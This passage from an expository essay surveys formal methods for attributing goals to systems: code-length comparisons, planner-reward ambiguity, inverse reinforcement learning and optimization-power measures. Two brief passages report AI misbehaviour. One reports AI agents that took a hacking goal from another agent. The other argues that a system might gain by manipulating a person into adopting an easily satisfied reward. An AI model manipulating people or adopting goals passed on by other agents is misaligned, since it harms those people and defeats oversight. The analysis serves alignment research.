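1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n,

so an observer who allows for switches that never happen uses only log2(n) extra bits. A constant switching chance of 5% would add 0.074 bits at every step, or 74 bits over 1,000 steps, where the declining chance adds 10. Summing over all sequences of four goals across 25 steps would mean adding up about 10^15 terms. Veness and colleagues avoid this by keeping one running weight per model and, at each step, moving a small part of the total weight back to all of them.

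A goal that can change at every step could fit any behavior, as the contrived utility function does, but under the switching prior each change makes the description longer. With four balloons, a change of goal at step 20 takes ln 21 + ln 4 ≈ 4.4 nats, while stating a single move outright takes only ln 4 ≈ 1.4. Changing goals to explain one move therefore always takes more nats than listing the move. A new goal has to predict about four moves in a row before it shortens the description, so goals that change with each action can't shorten it.

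The running weights also show when the observer could have known the goal. One balloon becomes unlikely early in the run, but the posterior doesn't distinguish the other three until much later. The observer becomes certain that the goal is the green balloon only after the triangle turns around and passes the entrance to the middle corridor.

Systems also change goals outside toy examples. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not a human. A single goal for each agent's whole run would have been a poor description of its behavior.

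### What the observer lets in

The grid-world results depend on which goals and devices the observer admits. The four goals all concern balloons, so 45.55 nats is the length of the wall follower's path for an agent that wants a balloon. Orseau and colleagues mention a more tempting description, "it wants to avoid walls," and argue that it loses its appeal beside a simple reaction to walls, but that goal was not among the four. It would probably have lost anyway, because it fits the path perfectly but predicts little of it. Next to one wall, it leaves three directions equally good, so each step takes ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats to describe. After 19 such steps, the description would be longer than the device's total.

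The same calculation rules out a goal that is indifferent to everything. An agent with this goal never errs, because every action is equally good for it. But the formula spreads probability evenly over equally good actions, so a description using this goal is no shorter than one that treats the actions as uniformly random.

The devices were also limited because they could not see past the next cell or remember more than one action, so they could not follow a route around several corners. If an observer allowed devices with a map, the device description of the path to the balloon would be shorter, perhaps even shorter than the goal description.

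Admitting every computable device causes a new problem, because a program that contains a planner and a goal is itself a device. If the planner takes 500 bits, the device description of any agent is at most 500 bits longer than the agent description, however elaborate the agent's behavior. Similarly, if every computable utility function counts as a goal, the contrived function lets us describe any deterministic device as an agent using a few extra bits. This took 5 bits in the earlier example, so the odds in favor of calling a stone a device could never rise much above 32 to 1.

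Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for their computing time as well as their length (with what is called a speed prior), so that running a planner inside a device counts against it. This biases the comparison toward agents instead, because the agent description's planning still carries no penalty, and everything could end up looking like an agent. Suppose a device's program takes 50 bits, and its running time adds the equivalent of 30 more. The contrived function copies the same program into a goal of 55 bits and avoids the other 30, so the agent description scores 25 bits better without explaining anything.

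Orseau and colleagues propose squaring the prior weight of each goal, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ for a goal of ℓ bits, which doubles the goal's length. The contrived function then takes 110 bits, so the 80-bit device description is preferred. Good goals also become longer, but the change matters little for short ones. In the forty-move example, the 15-bit corner goal would take 30 bits, for a total of 50, which is still well below the 81 for random moves. A sensible but complicated goal of 60 bits would have to save 60 more bits than before. They offer the factor of two as an example and don't derive it, so a complicated agent could be classed as a device only because the observer chose two instead of one and a half. The grid-world experiments don't use the remedy because they consider only four equally weighted goals, none of them contrived.

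### The stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo

These choices also affect the three examples that Orseau and colleagues discuss informally. The goal "wants to reach the ground" does not predict the stone's path, but a richer list of goals would include minimizing a quantity called the action, which physics textbooks use to derive the parabola. A stone with that goal would fall exactly as Newton's laws predict, and the goal takes about as long to state as the laws. With that list, the stone is as much a borderline case as the thermostat.

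A condition proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* helps explain why the thermostat is borderline. He describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. The goal of getting food unites these behaviors, but a physiological account would find nothing common to them that the animal's other behavior lacks. Each new way of finding food adds a line to the device description without making the description of the goal any longer. A thermostat has only one way of keeping the room warm, so its device description is one line long and there are no separate behaviors for a goal to unite.

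AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves, is the opposite case. It can play at a high level without searching ahead, so it reacts to the board much as a device does. But a description of it as a device would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive. Dennett made a similar point in *Intentional Systems*, observing that chess computers have too many critical physical parts for anyone to predict their moves from physics. He reserved the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, such as a flooded or unplugged computer, which have a short physical description.

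To count the bits for AlphaGo, however, the observer needs the best move in every position. Finding perfect play in Go takes far too much computation, so the observer would have to use an imperfect program as the standard. The formula also assumes that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over the remaining moves, but strong players' mistakes tend to be reasonable moves. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses every game to a grandmaster is plainly trying to win, but a code based on perfect moves with occasional random errors would describe the games badly.

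### Later formal versions of the intentional stance

McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some pairing of a goal and an environment. They describe this as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem," and it shows that the existence of a fitting goal can't identify a system as an agent. They present this as a challenge to the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues, and in the companion paper they question whether behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

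The challenge does not refute the calculation, because the calculation measures how much prior weight the fitting goals have, not whether a fitting goal exists. But the challenge does show that the result depends on the prior weights. A prior that gave contrived goals as much weight as simple ones would make every deterministic system look like an agent.

McGregor and colleagues also treat the environment as part of what the observer attributes to the agent. In the grid world, the observer assumes that the agent knows the map, so a robot that drives to an empty corner where the charger used to be has either made errors or wants something else. In their framework, the robot may instead believe that the charger is still there. This makes beliefs and goals hard to separate. Suppose that a system wants to succeed at least once, and that on its first step it either succeeds and enters room X or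 fails and enters room Y. Action A then brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the system can't tell the rooms apart. Even if X is 90% likely, the best action is B, because in X the system has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. An observer who assumed that the system wanted its second action to succeed would conclude that it believed it was in Y.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent, instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only partial information about the true state of its surroundings. A system passes the check if its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about that state that change correctly with each new observation, and if its actions are the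 best ones given those beliefs and the goal. The result for each proposed POMDP is yes or no, instead of a probability.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, show that a test of this kind is easy to pass. The observer picks a set G of acceptable combinations of system state and environment state, such as those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 and 25 °C. The system is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once inside. For each system state x, the observer can list the environment states that occur with x in R and treat this list as what the system believes in state x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update as a reasoner's would, apart from some forgetting, and that they always imply that the goal is met. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having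 a model of its environment.

A doorstop passes this test. It has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Their theorem doesn't measure how much a system differs from the doorstop, but they suggest that numerical scores could rank interpretations. Code length would be one such score. "It stays where it is" describes the doorstop in a few bits, and a description that uses a goal can't be shorter.

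*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that each of four conditions for agency holds only relative to a reference frame, which the observer chooses. It suggests, as one option, turning Dennett's intentional stance into a rule that selects frames by how well they predict or explain. The comparison between devices and agents is such a rule when the frame already fixes what counts as the system, its inputs and its outputs.

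There is still no agreed definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety* lists, among the things still needed, precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that could be used to measure an AI system. It also describes a view of agents in which the goal is a probability distribution, and the agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions by minimizing quantities based on surprise. The surprise of an event is the logarithm of 1 over its probability, which is also its code length. On this view, bits measure the agent's success as well as the length of the observer's description.

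McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on what a system can compute or remember will provide a way to rank attributions. For example, a driver has to take the second exit to get home, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses his exit. The best he can do is turn off at random, with the same fixed probability at each exit. Without limits on memory, a randomizing policy is never the only best one, but for a driver with no memory it is. The behavior a goal predicts therefore depends on what the system can remember, so an observer has to describe those limits along with the goal.

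## Separating the goal from the planning

So far the observer has mostly assumed that the robot takes a best action apart from random errors, and has then looked for the goal. An observer who doesn't know how well a system plans has to infer the goal and the planning together.

Armstrong and Mindermann study the human version of this problem. They split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly π when given R.

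The observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, and knows how the environment responds to each action. The observer can therefore already predict everything the person does, so watching longer can't help in choosing between pairs of goal and planning method that fit the policy. Simplicity might help, because goals tend to have short descriptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in an early paper on inferring rewards from behavior, valued reward functions partly because they describe behavior more concisely than a policy does.

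### Every goal fits every policy

The corner robot with the downward-facing sensor is a simple example of the difficulty. We can reduce its world to two states, clear floor ahead and black floor ahead, and two actions, going straight (S) and going around (A). The robot goes straight on clear floor and around black floor, so its policy is SA. Four possible goals each favor one action in each state, and a fifth favors neither action in either state. The table gives the policy each of five planners produces from each goal, with the robot's actual policy in bold.

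| Goal | Always right | Always wrong | Wrong only at black floor | Wrong only on clear floor | Ignores the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive early | SS | AA | **SA** | AS | **SA** |
| Arrive early, but keep off black floor | **SA** | AS | SS | AA | **SA** |
| Arrive late, but cross black floor | AS | **SA** | AA | SS | **SA** |
| Arrive late | AA | SS | AS | **SA** | **SA** |
| Nothing | any | any | any | any | **SA** |

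Every row contains the robot's policy. Suppose the observer starts with all 25 pairs equally likely, and expects a planner that is indifferent among the four policies to produce each with equal probability. After seeing everything the robot does, the observer still gives each goal a probability of 1/5.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because one planner ignores its input and always returns π. The lamp experiment adds a third state to the table but still doesn't distinguish a faulty sensor from a dislike of black floor. If the robot crosses the lit strip, a flawless planner with the goal "keep off black floor unless it is lit" explains this as well as a faulty sensor does.

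Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it does not change which actions are best. Two goals that lead an optimal agent to the same behavior in one environment often lead to different behavior in another, so an observer can distinguish them by watching the agent in enough environments. Ambiguity about the planner can remain even after all of these observations.

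Separating the goal from the planning matters most to someone who wants to act on the inferred goal, such as the designer of an assistant that should help a person. The assistant's regret is the highest expected total reward it could have earned under the person's true reward function minus the total it does earn. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that see a possibly distorted version of their true reward. They prove that if the distortion could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

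The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the assistant's policy earns V. The assistant's regret is then M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the assistant earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the theorem. For example, if totals can run from −100 to 100, an assistant that can't rule out either R or −R has a regret of at least 100 under one of them.

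An unknown planner has the same effect as an unknown distortion, so Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to their case. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted their paper, objected that this part was hardly new. The bound also concerns only the worst case, and it holds only while every reward function remains possible. A prior that favors simple planner-reward pairs might rule out enough reward functions that the bound no longer holds.

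### Three degenerate pairs

The paper's main result is that a simplicity prior does not rule out the pairs that matter. It concerns three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy π and say nothing useful about what the person wants:

- The indifferent planner, which returns π whatever reward it receives, paired with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with R_π, the contrived reward for doing whatever π does.
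- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with −R_π.

The indifferent pair amounts to a device description. The anti-greedy pair describes someone who hates everything they do and chooses it for that reason. In the robot's table, the three pairs are the bottom right cell; "always right" with "arrive early, but keep off black floor"; and "always wrong" with "arrive late, but cross black floor".

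Armstrong and Mindermann then show that all three are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Take the shortest program that outputs some compatible pair (p, R), however sensible or strange. Running p on R gives the policy π. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair:

1. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that discards its input and returns π, and add the zero reward.
2. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that runs π in the current state, compares the result with the proposed action, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if not. Then add a planner that loops over the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward.
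3. For the anti-greedy pair, build the greedy pair and put a minus sign on both halves.

The negative of a planner p, written −p, does with R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) always produces the same policy as (p, R). In the table, negating both turns "arrive early" with a planner that fails on black floor into "arrive late" with a planner that fails on clear floor.

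How many bits the extra instructions take depends on the language. A language is c-reasonable if none of these four constructions (building one of the three degenerate pairs, or negating both halves of a pair) ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits. The theorem follows at once. Let the simplest compatible pair have length K_min. Each degenerate pair can be built from it, so in a c-reasonable language

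K(degenerate pair) ≤ K_min + c.

A similar bound holds in both directions for the negated pair. Negating (p, R) adds at most c bits to its description, and negating the result gives back (p, R), so the two lengths differ by at most c bits. If c is 5 bits, neither pair can be more than 32 times as probable as the other. An assistant that pursued the wrong pair's reward function would do as much harm as it could.

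The proof covers every c-reasonable language. The claim that ordinary programming languages are c-reasonable for a small c rests on an argument rather than a proof, but the argument is strong because each construction takes only a loop, a comparison or a change of sign. Some artificial languages are not c-reasonable for a small c, such as one designed to write the sensible pair as a single 0 and give every other pair an enormous length. The paper also sketches a proof that penalizing running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

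Excluding the three pairs by name would be easy but would achieve little. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested to the researchers, would exclude all three, since each has one trivial half. But an observer could then use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity between the two halves in any proportion. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposes instead that the policy must be far more complex than the goal.

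### Is the sensible pair simpler or more complex?

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but it doesn't show where to find the sensible pair, which matches human judgments about what a person wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is far from the minimum. To see why this matters, suppose c is 20 bits and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits. If that pair is the sensible one, it is at most 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as each degenerate pair. If the sensible pair instead takes 1,200 bits, each degenerate pair is at least 2^180 times as probable as the sensible one.

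The main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains detailed information about the person's mistakes. A planner and a reward function together determine how much the person loses in each state by not acting optimally. This loss is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and one unit at every step for the anti-greedy pair. For the sensible pair, the losses form a complicated table. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get such details right, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the table of losses.

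That makes the sensible pair longer than the degenerate ones only if no short program can work out the table from the policy. The researchers offer evidence that none can. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle of rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People even assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Whoever splits the policy into planning and a goal therefore adds information about their own culture, personality and recent history. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a general recipe and have not found one.

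This evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle the question. Disagreement among judges shows that people don't all use one short recipe, but such a recipe could still exist. The failure of a long search is weak evidence, because no search can rule out a short description. The same NIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in an earlier draft strong and unjustified, then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version calls the claim an informal conjecture.

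A sceptic can also argue that the shortest program for a person's policy might itself run a recognizable planner on a recognizable reward function. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus a wrapper, so the sensible pair would be the simplest, if only by a few bits. Physics has similar wrappers, since any theory has a rival in which the universe starts out empty and the only law is a program that prints everything the original theory predicts. The rival takes only slightly more bits, and nobody gives up on simple laws because of it.

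Physicists can usually ignore rival theories that predict the same things. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares general relativity with a theory that makes identical predictions, so it can never matter in practice which of the two is right. The choice does matter for preferences, because an assistant that maximizes R and one that maximizes −R do opposite things. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the distinction in Dennett's terms. Observers take the intentional stance to predict a person, and a degenerate pair of planner and reward predicts as well as any other. Observers who intend to satisfy the person's preferences attribute them for a different purpose.

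Failing to separate a person's goal from their planning could give an AI system a reason to manipulate them. If the system manipulates a person into pursuing a new reward, their later behavior fits two readings equally well. Either the person is rational and wants the new reward, or they still want the old one and the manipulation has overridden their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann calculate that a system which gives the rational reading even a small probability may gain by manipulating the person, because it can pick a new reward that is very easy to satisfy.

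### Normative assumptions

Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, a limit they compare to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People do infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Armstrong's later research agenda, the subject of the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), leaves most of the inference to an AI system but has people supply the assumptions.

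A few assumptions narrow the goals in the robot's table to one. Assuming that the robot has a goal and responds to it removes the bottom row and the last column. Assuming that it isn't wrong everywhere removes "always wrong" and, with it, the goal of arriving late but crossing black floor, which leaves three goals. If the observer also assumes as few mistakes as possible, only "arrive early, but keep off black floor" is left. For a robot with a faulty sensor, this answer is wrong, but it is far better than the opposite of its true goal.

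Most inverse reinforcement learning makes the strong normative assumption that people choose actions with Boltzmann noise, so that better actions are more probable. This yields a definite reward function once the observer adds a convention for choosing among equivalent ones. But the method provides no way to detect that the assumption is false, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly what a Boltzmann planner would follow for some reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this function need not be the agent's own.

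How much a wrong assumption about the planner distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the person is only more or less noisy than the observer assumed, the observer recovers the true reward multiplied by a constant, which preserves the ranking of outcomes. The paper has to exclude people who never err, because the noise makes the reward identifiable. Other wrong assumptions can do far more damage. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the planner can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

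Researchers have therefore made the assumed planner more realistic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allow for people who look ahead a limited distance that can vary. They used data from 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model has a single reward function and several planners. For the road crossing, the planners add up the reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and estimate the value of what comes after. A learned rule sets how much weight each planner gets in each state. On unseen episodes of the crossing task, the model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the standard method with unlimited foresight. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

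The planning depths also correlated with people's reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the model captures something real about how they plan. But better prediction can't confirm the reward function, because the indifferent pair would predict every action perfectly. Based on earlier experiments, Kim and colleagues assume that all the planners share one reward, and their method can only find rewards that meet this condition.

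In other recent work, researchers set the assumption about planning by hand. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person to repeat a task while paying attention to features that earlier demonstrations left unclear. The robot then models the person as highly rational about those features and less rational about the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time, since someone still learning a task will change how they act even if their preferences stay the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether a reward function can represent human preferences at all. If it can't, no pair of reward function and planner is correct.

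### Learning the planner from data

Instead of choosing a planner, an observer could watch the same person do many tasks and learn how they plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tests this with simulated people in small grid worlds. It assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which rules out planners that change arbitrarily between tasks. This doesn't rule out the negated pair, because minimizing −R produces the same behavior as maximizing R in every task. The paper therefore adds another assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks.

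They built in near-optimality by first training a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusting the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the observed behavior. They also ran the method without the first step. The table gives the results when the simulated person was optimal. The middle column shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant would earn by planning with the inferred reward function, and the right-hand column shows how often the model correctly predicted the person's actions after the walls moved.

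| How the planner started | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to be near-optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| No such training | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without the normative assumption, the model predicted behavior better but learned almost nothing about the goal, so choosing between the two models by their predictions would have favored the wrong one. It earned 2.6% for all twelve kinds of simulated people, whatever their biases, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behavior it was given.

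Known rewards solve the sign problem in a different way. Suppose the observer knows that the robot wants to arrive early in one room, but sees it go around black floor. Of the planners in the table that respond to the goal, only "wrong only at black floor" fits this behavior. If the same robot goes straight across black floor in another room, where its goal is unknown, the observer can infer that it is trying to avoid it.

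Schwarzer and colleagues apply this idea without modeling the planner. They train a network on tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer the reward directly from behavior. On the grid-world benchmark from the earlier study, it came close to the maximum for every kind of biased person. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 examples of behavior in each. In one test, the arm only reached toward the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward, while methods that imitate the behavior made no progress. In other tests, the arm reached for a point displaced from the real target, in the extreme case its mirror image. The displacement could be detected from the known rewards, so the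 network learned to correct for it.

They prove that with enough data the method approaches the best inference that the behavior allows, provided that new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training examples. This condition replaces the normative assumption. If the arm reached for mirror images during training and for the real targets afterwards, the network would still correct for a displacement that was no longer there, and the new behavior might not reveal the mistake. The method also requires known rewards for the training tasks. In a simulator the researchers write them, but for people they would have to come from ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions, and the observer would again have to decide how far to trust these as evidence of people's goals.

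## Penalizing complicated utility functions

Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planner-goal pairs remain simple because a bad or trivial planner can compensate for anything in the goal. An observer can instead assume that the system is good at getting what it wants, and penalize only the complexity of the goal. A goal's score is then the amount of optimization it accounts for minus the number of bits needed to state it.

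### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) measures optimization by the share of possible outcomes that serve the goal at least as well as the actual outcome. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power, which is log2(1/share). In an example from *How to measure optimisation power*, a solution that only one random try in a million would match has 19.9 bits.

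In the forty-move example, two directions were equally good on twenty of the steps, so 2^20 of the 2^80 possible records would have done as well as the actual one. This share is 2^−60, so the optimization power is 60 bits. Subtracting the 15 bits for the corner goal leaves a net score of 45.

The calculation also works for a robot that makes mistakes. Suppose the robot took the best direction on 90 of 100 moves. Only a 2^−140.1 share of the possible records do at least as well, so its optimization power is 140.1 bits. Subtracting 4 bits for the goal leaves a net score of 136.1 bits. The two-part code saved 129.5 bits for the same robot. The difference comes almost entirely from the 6.7 bits that the two-part code uses to state the number of mistakes. Optimization power doesn't need those bits because it counts every record with ten mistakes or fewer.

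A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected to this feature, comparing it to the p-values of classical statistics. Bayes's rule uses the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis, not the probability of a result at least as good. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though only one random result in 1,024 is at least as good.

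Yudkowsky connects the measure to message length. If someone tells us what a mind wants and how powerful it is, we should be able to describe later events more briefly. We use part of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer at all, find its target and estimate its power. Knowing these things then has to shorten the description of the remaining evidence by at least as many bits as we used. Like the comparison with device descriptions, his test also requires that no description without a goal does better. A goal gives the better description when we can't predict a system's next steps but can still predict where it will end up, even if we interfere with it.

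### Correcting for the search through many goals

An observer who tries enough goals will find one that fits even random behavior. Suppose there are 1,024 unrelated goals, and a robot that moves at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 10 bits of optimization power on each. The robot has about a 63% chance of reaching 10 bits on at least one of them. The penalty for complexity corrects for these chance fits.

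To see how, take one fixed goal U and draw a policy at random from a baseline, a distribution that represents behavior without optimization. For the robot, the baseline so far has been four equally likely directions at every step. Consider all the policies that reach m bits or more, and pick the one among them that does worst by the goal. The others all do at least as well as this one. Since it reaches m bits, at most a 2^−m share of the baseline does at least as well. Therefore

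P(power for U ≥ m) ≤ 2^−m.

Now let L(U) be the number of bits needed to state U. A net score of c or more requires a power of at least L(U) + c, and a random policy reaches that with probability at most 2^−(L(U) + c). The chance that this happens for at least one goal can't exceed the sum over all goals:

P(some U has a net score ≥ c) ≤ 2^−c × Σ_U 2^−L(U) ≤ 2^−c.

The last step uses the Kraft inequality to show that the bound holds for infinitely many goals at once, as long as the observer fixes the code before seeing the behavior. With 1,024 goals, each name takes 10 bits, so the random robot's lucky 10-bit match has a net score of zero. A net score of 10 would take 20 bits of optimization power, and the chance of a random robot reaching that on any of the goals is at most 1 in 1,024. Statisticians make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses and divide the allowed error rate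 among them. Here, simpler goals get a larger share of the error rate.

In the forty-move example, the contrived utility function has a net score of −5 under this rule. Only one record satisfies it, so it accounts for all 80 bits, but it takes 85 bits to state.

The bound shows that a policy drawn from the baseline is unlikely to get a high score, but not that a goal produced the behavior. The broken robot that circles the room took the best direction toward the charger on 50 of 100 moves, which gives the charger goal 23.8 bits of power and a net score of 19.8. A robot moving at random would have less than a one in 900,000 chance of such a score, so we can safely conclude that this robot isn't moving at random. But it is following the walls, and the charger goal's power would still rise above 200 bits over 1,000 moves.

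A better baseline gives more probability to policies that follow simple rules. Yudkowsky describes the problem using Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its programmers wrote it once, but its optimization power, measured against random moves, grows with each game. If the baseline instead gives each policy π a weight of 2^−K(π), the power can't exceed K(π), because the policies that do at least as well as π always include π itself. If the wall rule takes 30 bits, the robot following it has at most 30 bits of power for any goal, however long it drives.

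### A Bayesian version

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, weighs the same two quantities with Bayes's rule. His aim is moral. Preference utilitarianism holds that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, so it has to say whose preferences exist and what they are. He works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Nothing in such a world marks off some cells as an agent, so he asks about every structure s, meaning any pattern on a finite set of cells. The probability that s has the utility function u is

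P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is the prior, which he suggests should be lower for functions that take longer to describe. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have picked s. If many structures serve u equally well, the chooser could have picked any of them, so each has a low probability. For example, entropy increases almost everywhere, so its increase around an organism is little evidence that the organism wants it to increase.

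We can treat the forty-move record as a structure s. If the utility function u rewards the robot for reaching the corner, a chooser with that goal would pick evenly among the 2^20 equally good records, so P(s | u) is 2^−20. If u is indifferent to everything, P(s | u) is 2^−80. The ratio of these probabilities is 2^60, which is the optimization power again.

The two methods differ when behavior is imperfect. Oesterheld's formula uses the probability of the actual structure, so it avoids the p-value objection. But it needs a full account of how an approximately rational agent chooses, and he points out that decision theorists disagree about what rational choice is. He calls both P(u) and P(s) ultimately subjective.

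His formula also never gives the answer "no goal". The probabilities over utility functions always sum to 1. For meaningless structures, he relies on nearly all the probability going to constant functions, which make no difference to any decision. In a footnote he considers treating each utility function as a separate question, so that a structure could have several goals or none, much as a patient can have several diseases.

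Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of s" and "u was the goal of an entity that chose s" as equivalent. He argues that in a purely physical world, there are no true intentions behind the structure that the probabilities could describe. As a result, the formula attributes goals very liberally. Someone who wanted charged robots would have picked a charger bolted to the wall, so the formula would attribute that goal to the charger. He accepts that preferences may be everywhere, and defines the welfare of a structure as the average of all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities.

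### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (2023) applies the penalty to policies. It assigns each policy π a number g(π) for how agentic it is:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ whose expected utility under U and M is at least as high as that of π.

U is any computable function that assigns each infinite history of actions and observations a utility between 0 and 1. M is a reference machine, a universal programming language whose universal prior represents the agent's beliefs about its environment. To score a pair (U, M), the observer calculates the expected utility of π under those beliefs, finds the length of the shortest program for a policy with at least that expected utility, and subtracts the number of bits needed to specify U and M together. The supremum (sup) is the highest score over all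 pairs, or the limit that the scores approach if no pair reaches it. The observer measures all lengths in one fixed language, separate from M.

With U and M fixed, the measure is closely related to optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and a baseline that makes simple policies more probable. A policy that needs 500 bits therefore scores low for a goal if some 20-bit policy achieves that goal just as well.

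The beliefs need a penalty because strange beliefs can explain any behavior, as in McGregor and colleagues' construction. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, weighs all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards stay well above zero. But a language with such a prior built in must contain the whole policy, so K(U, M) is about as large as K(π) and the score drops to about zero.

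The contrived utility function fails for the same reason. Only π fully satisfies it, so the first term is K(π). Stating the function also takes about K(π) bits, so the difference is about zero. A goal that assigns every outcome the same utility also scores about zero, since the shortest program satisfies it. The contrived function therefore doesn't raise any policy's score.

A commenter on an earlier version of the idea suspected that this proved too much, because a short wrapper would turn any utility function for which π is best into a program for π, so the policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy had at first concluded something similar, since "the best policy for U" seems to describe a policy in K(U) bits plus a constant. But that phrase isn't a program. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can in general work out the best policy under it, and better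 approximations can take more bits. Kosoy still calls the measure a toy model, partly because a short program that runs for an enormous time can come very close to the ideal, and expects a realistic version to penalize computation.

Several properties are easy to check:

- The score of a computable policy is at most about K(π), because π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π. Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
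- AIXI's policy has an infinite score, because no computable policy does as well.
- There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores.
- Changing the fixed language changes the score by at most a constant.

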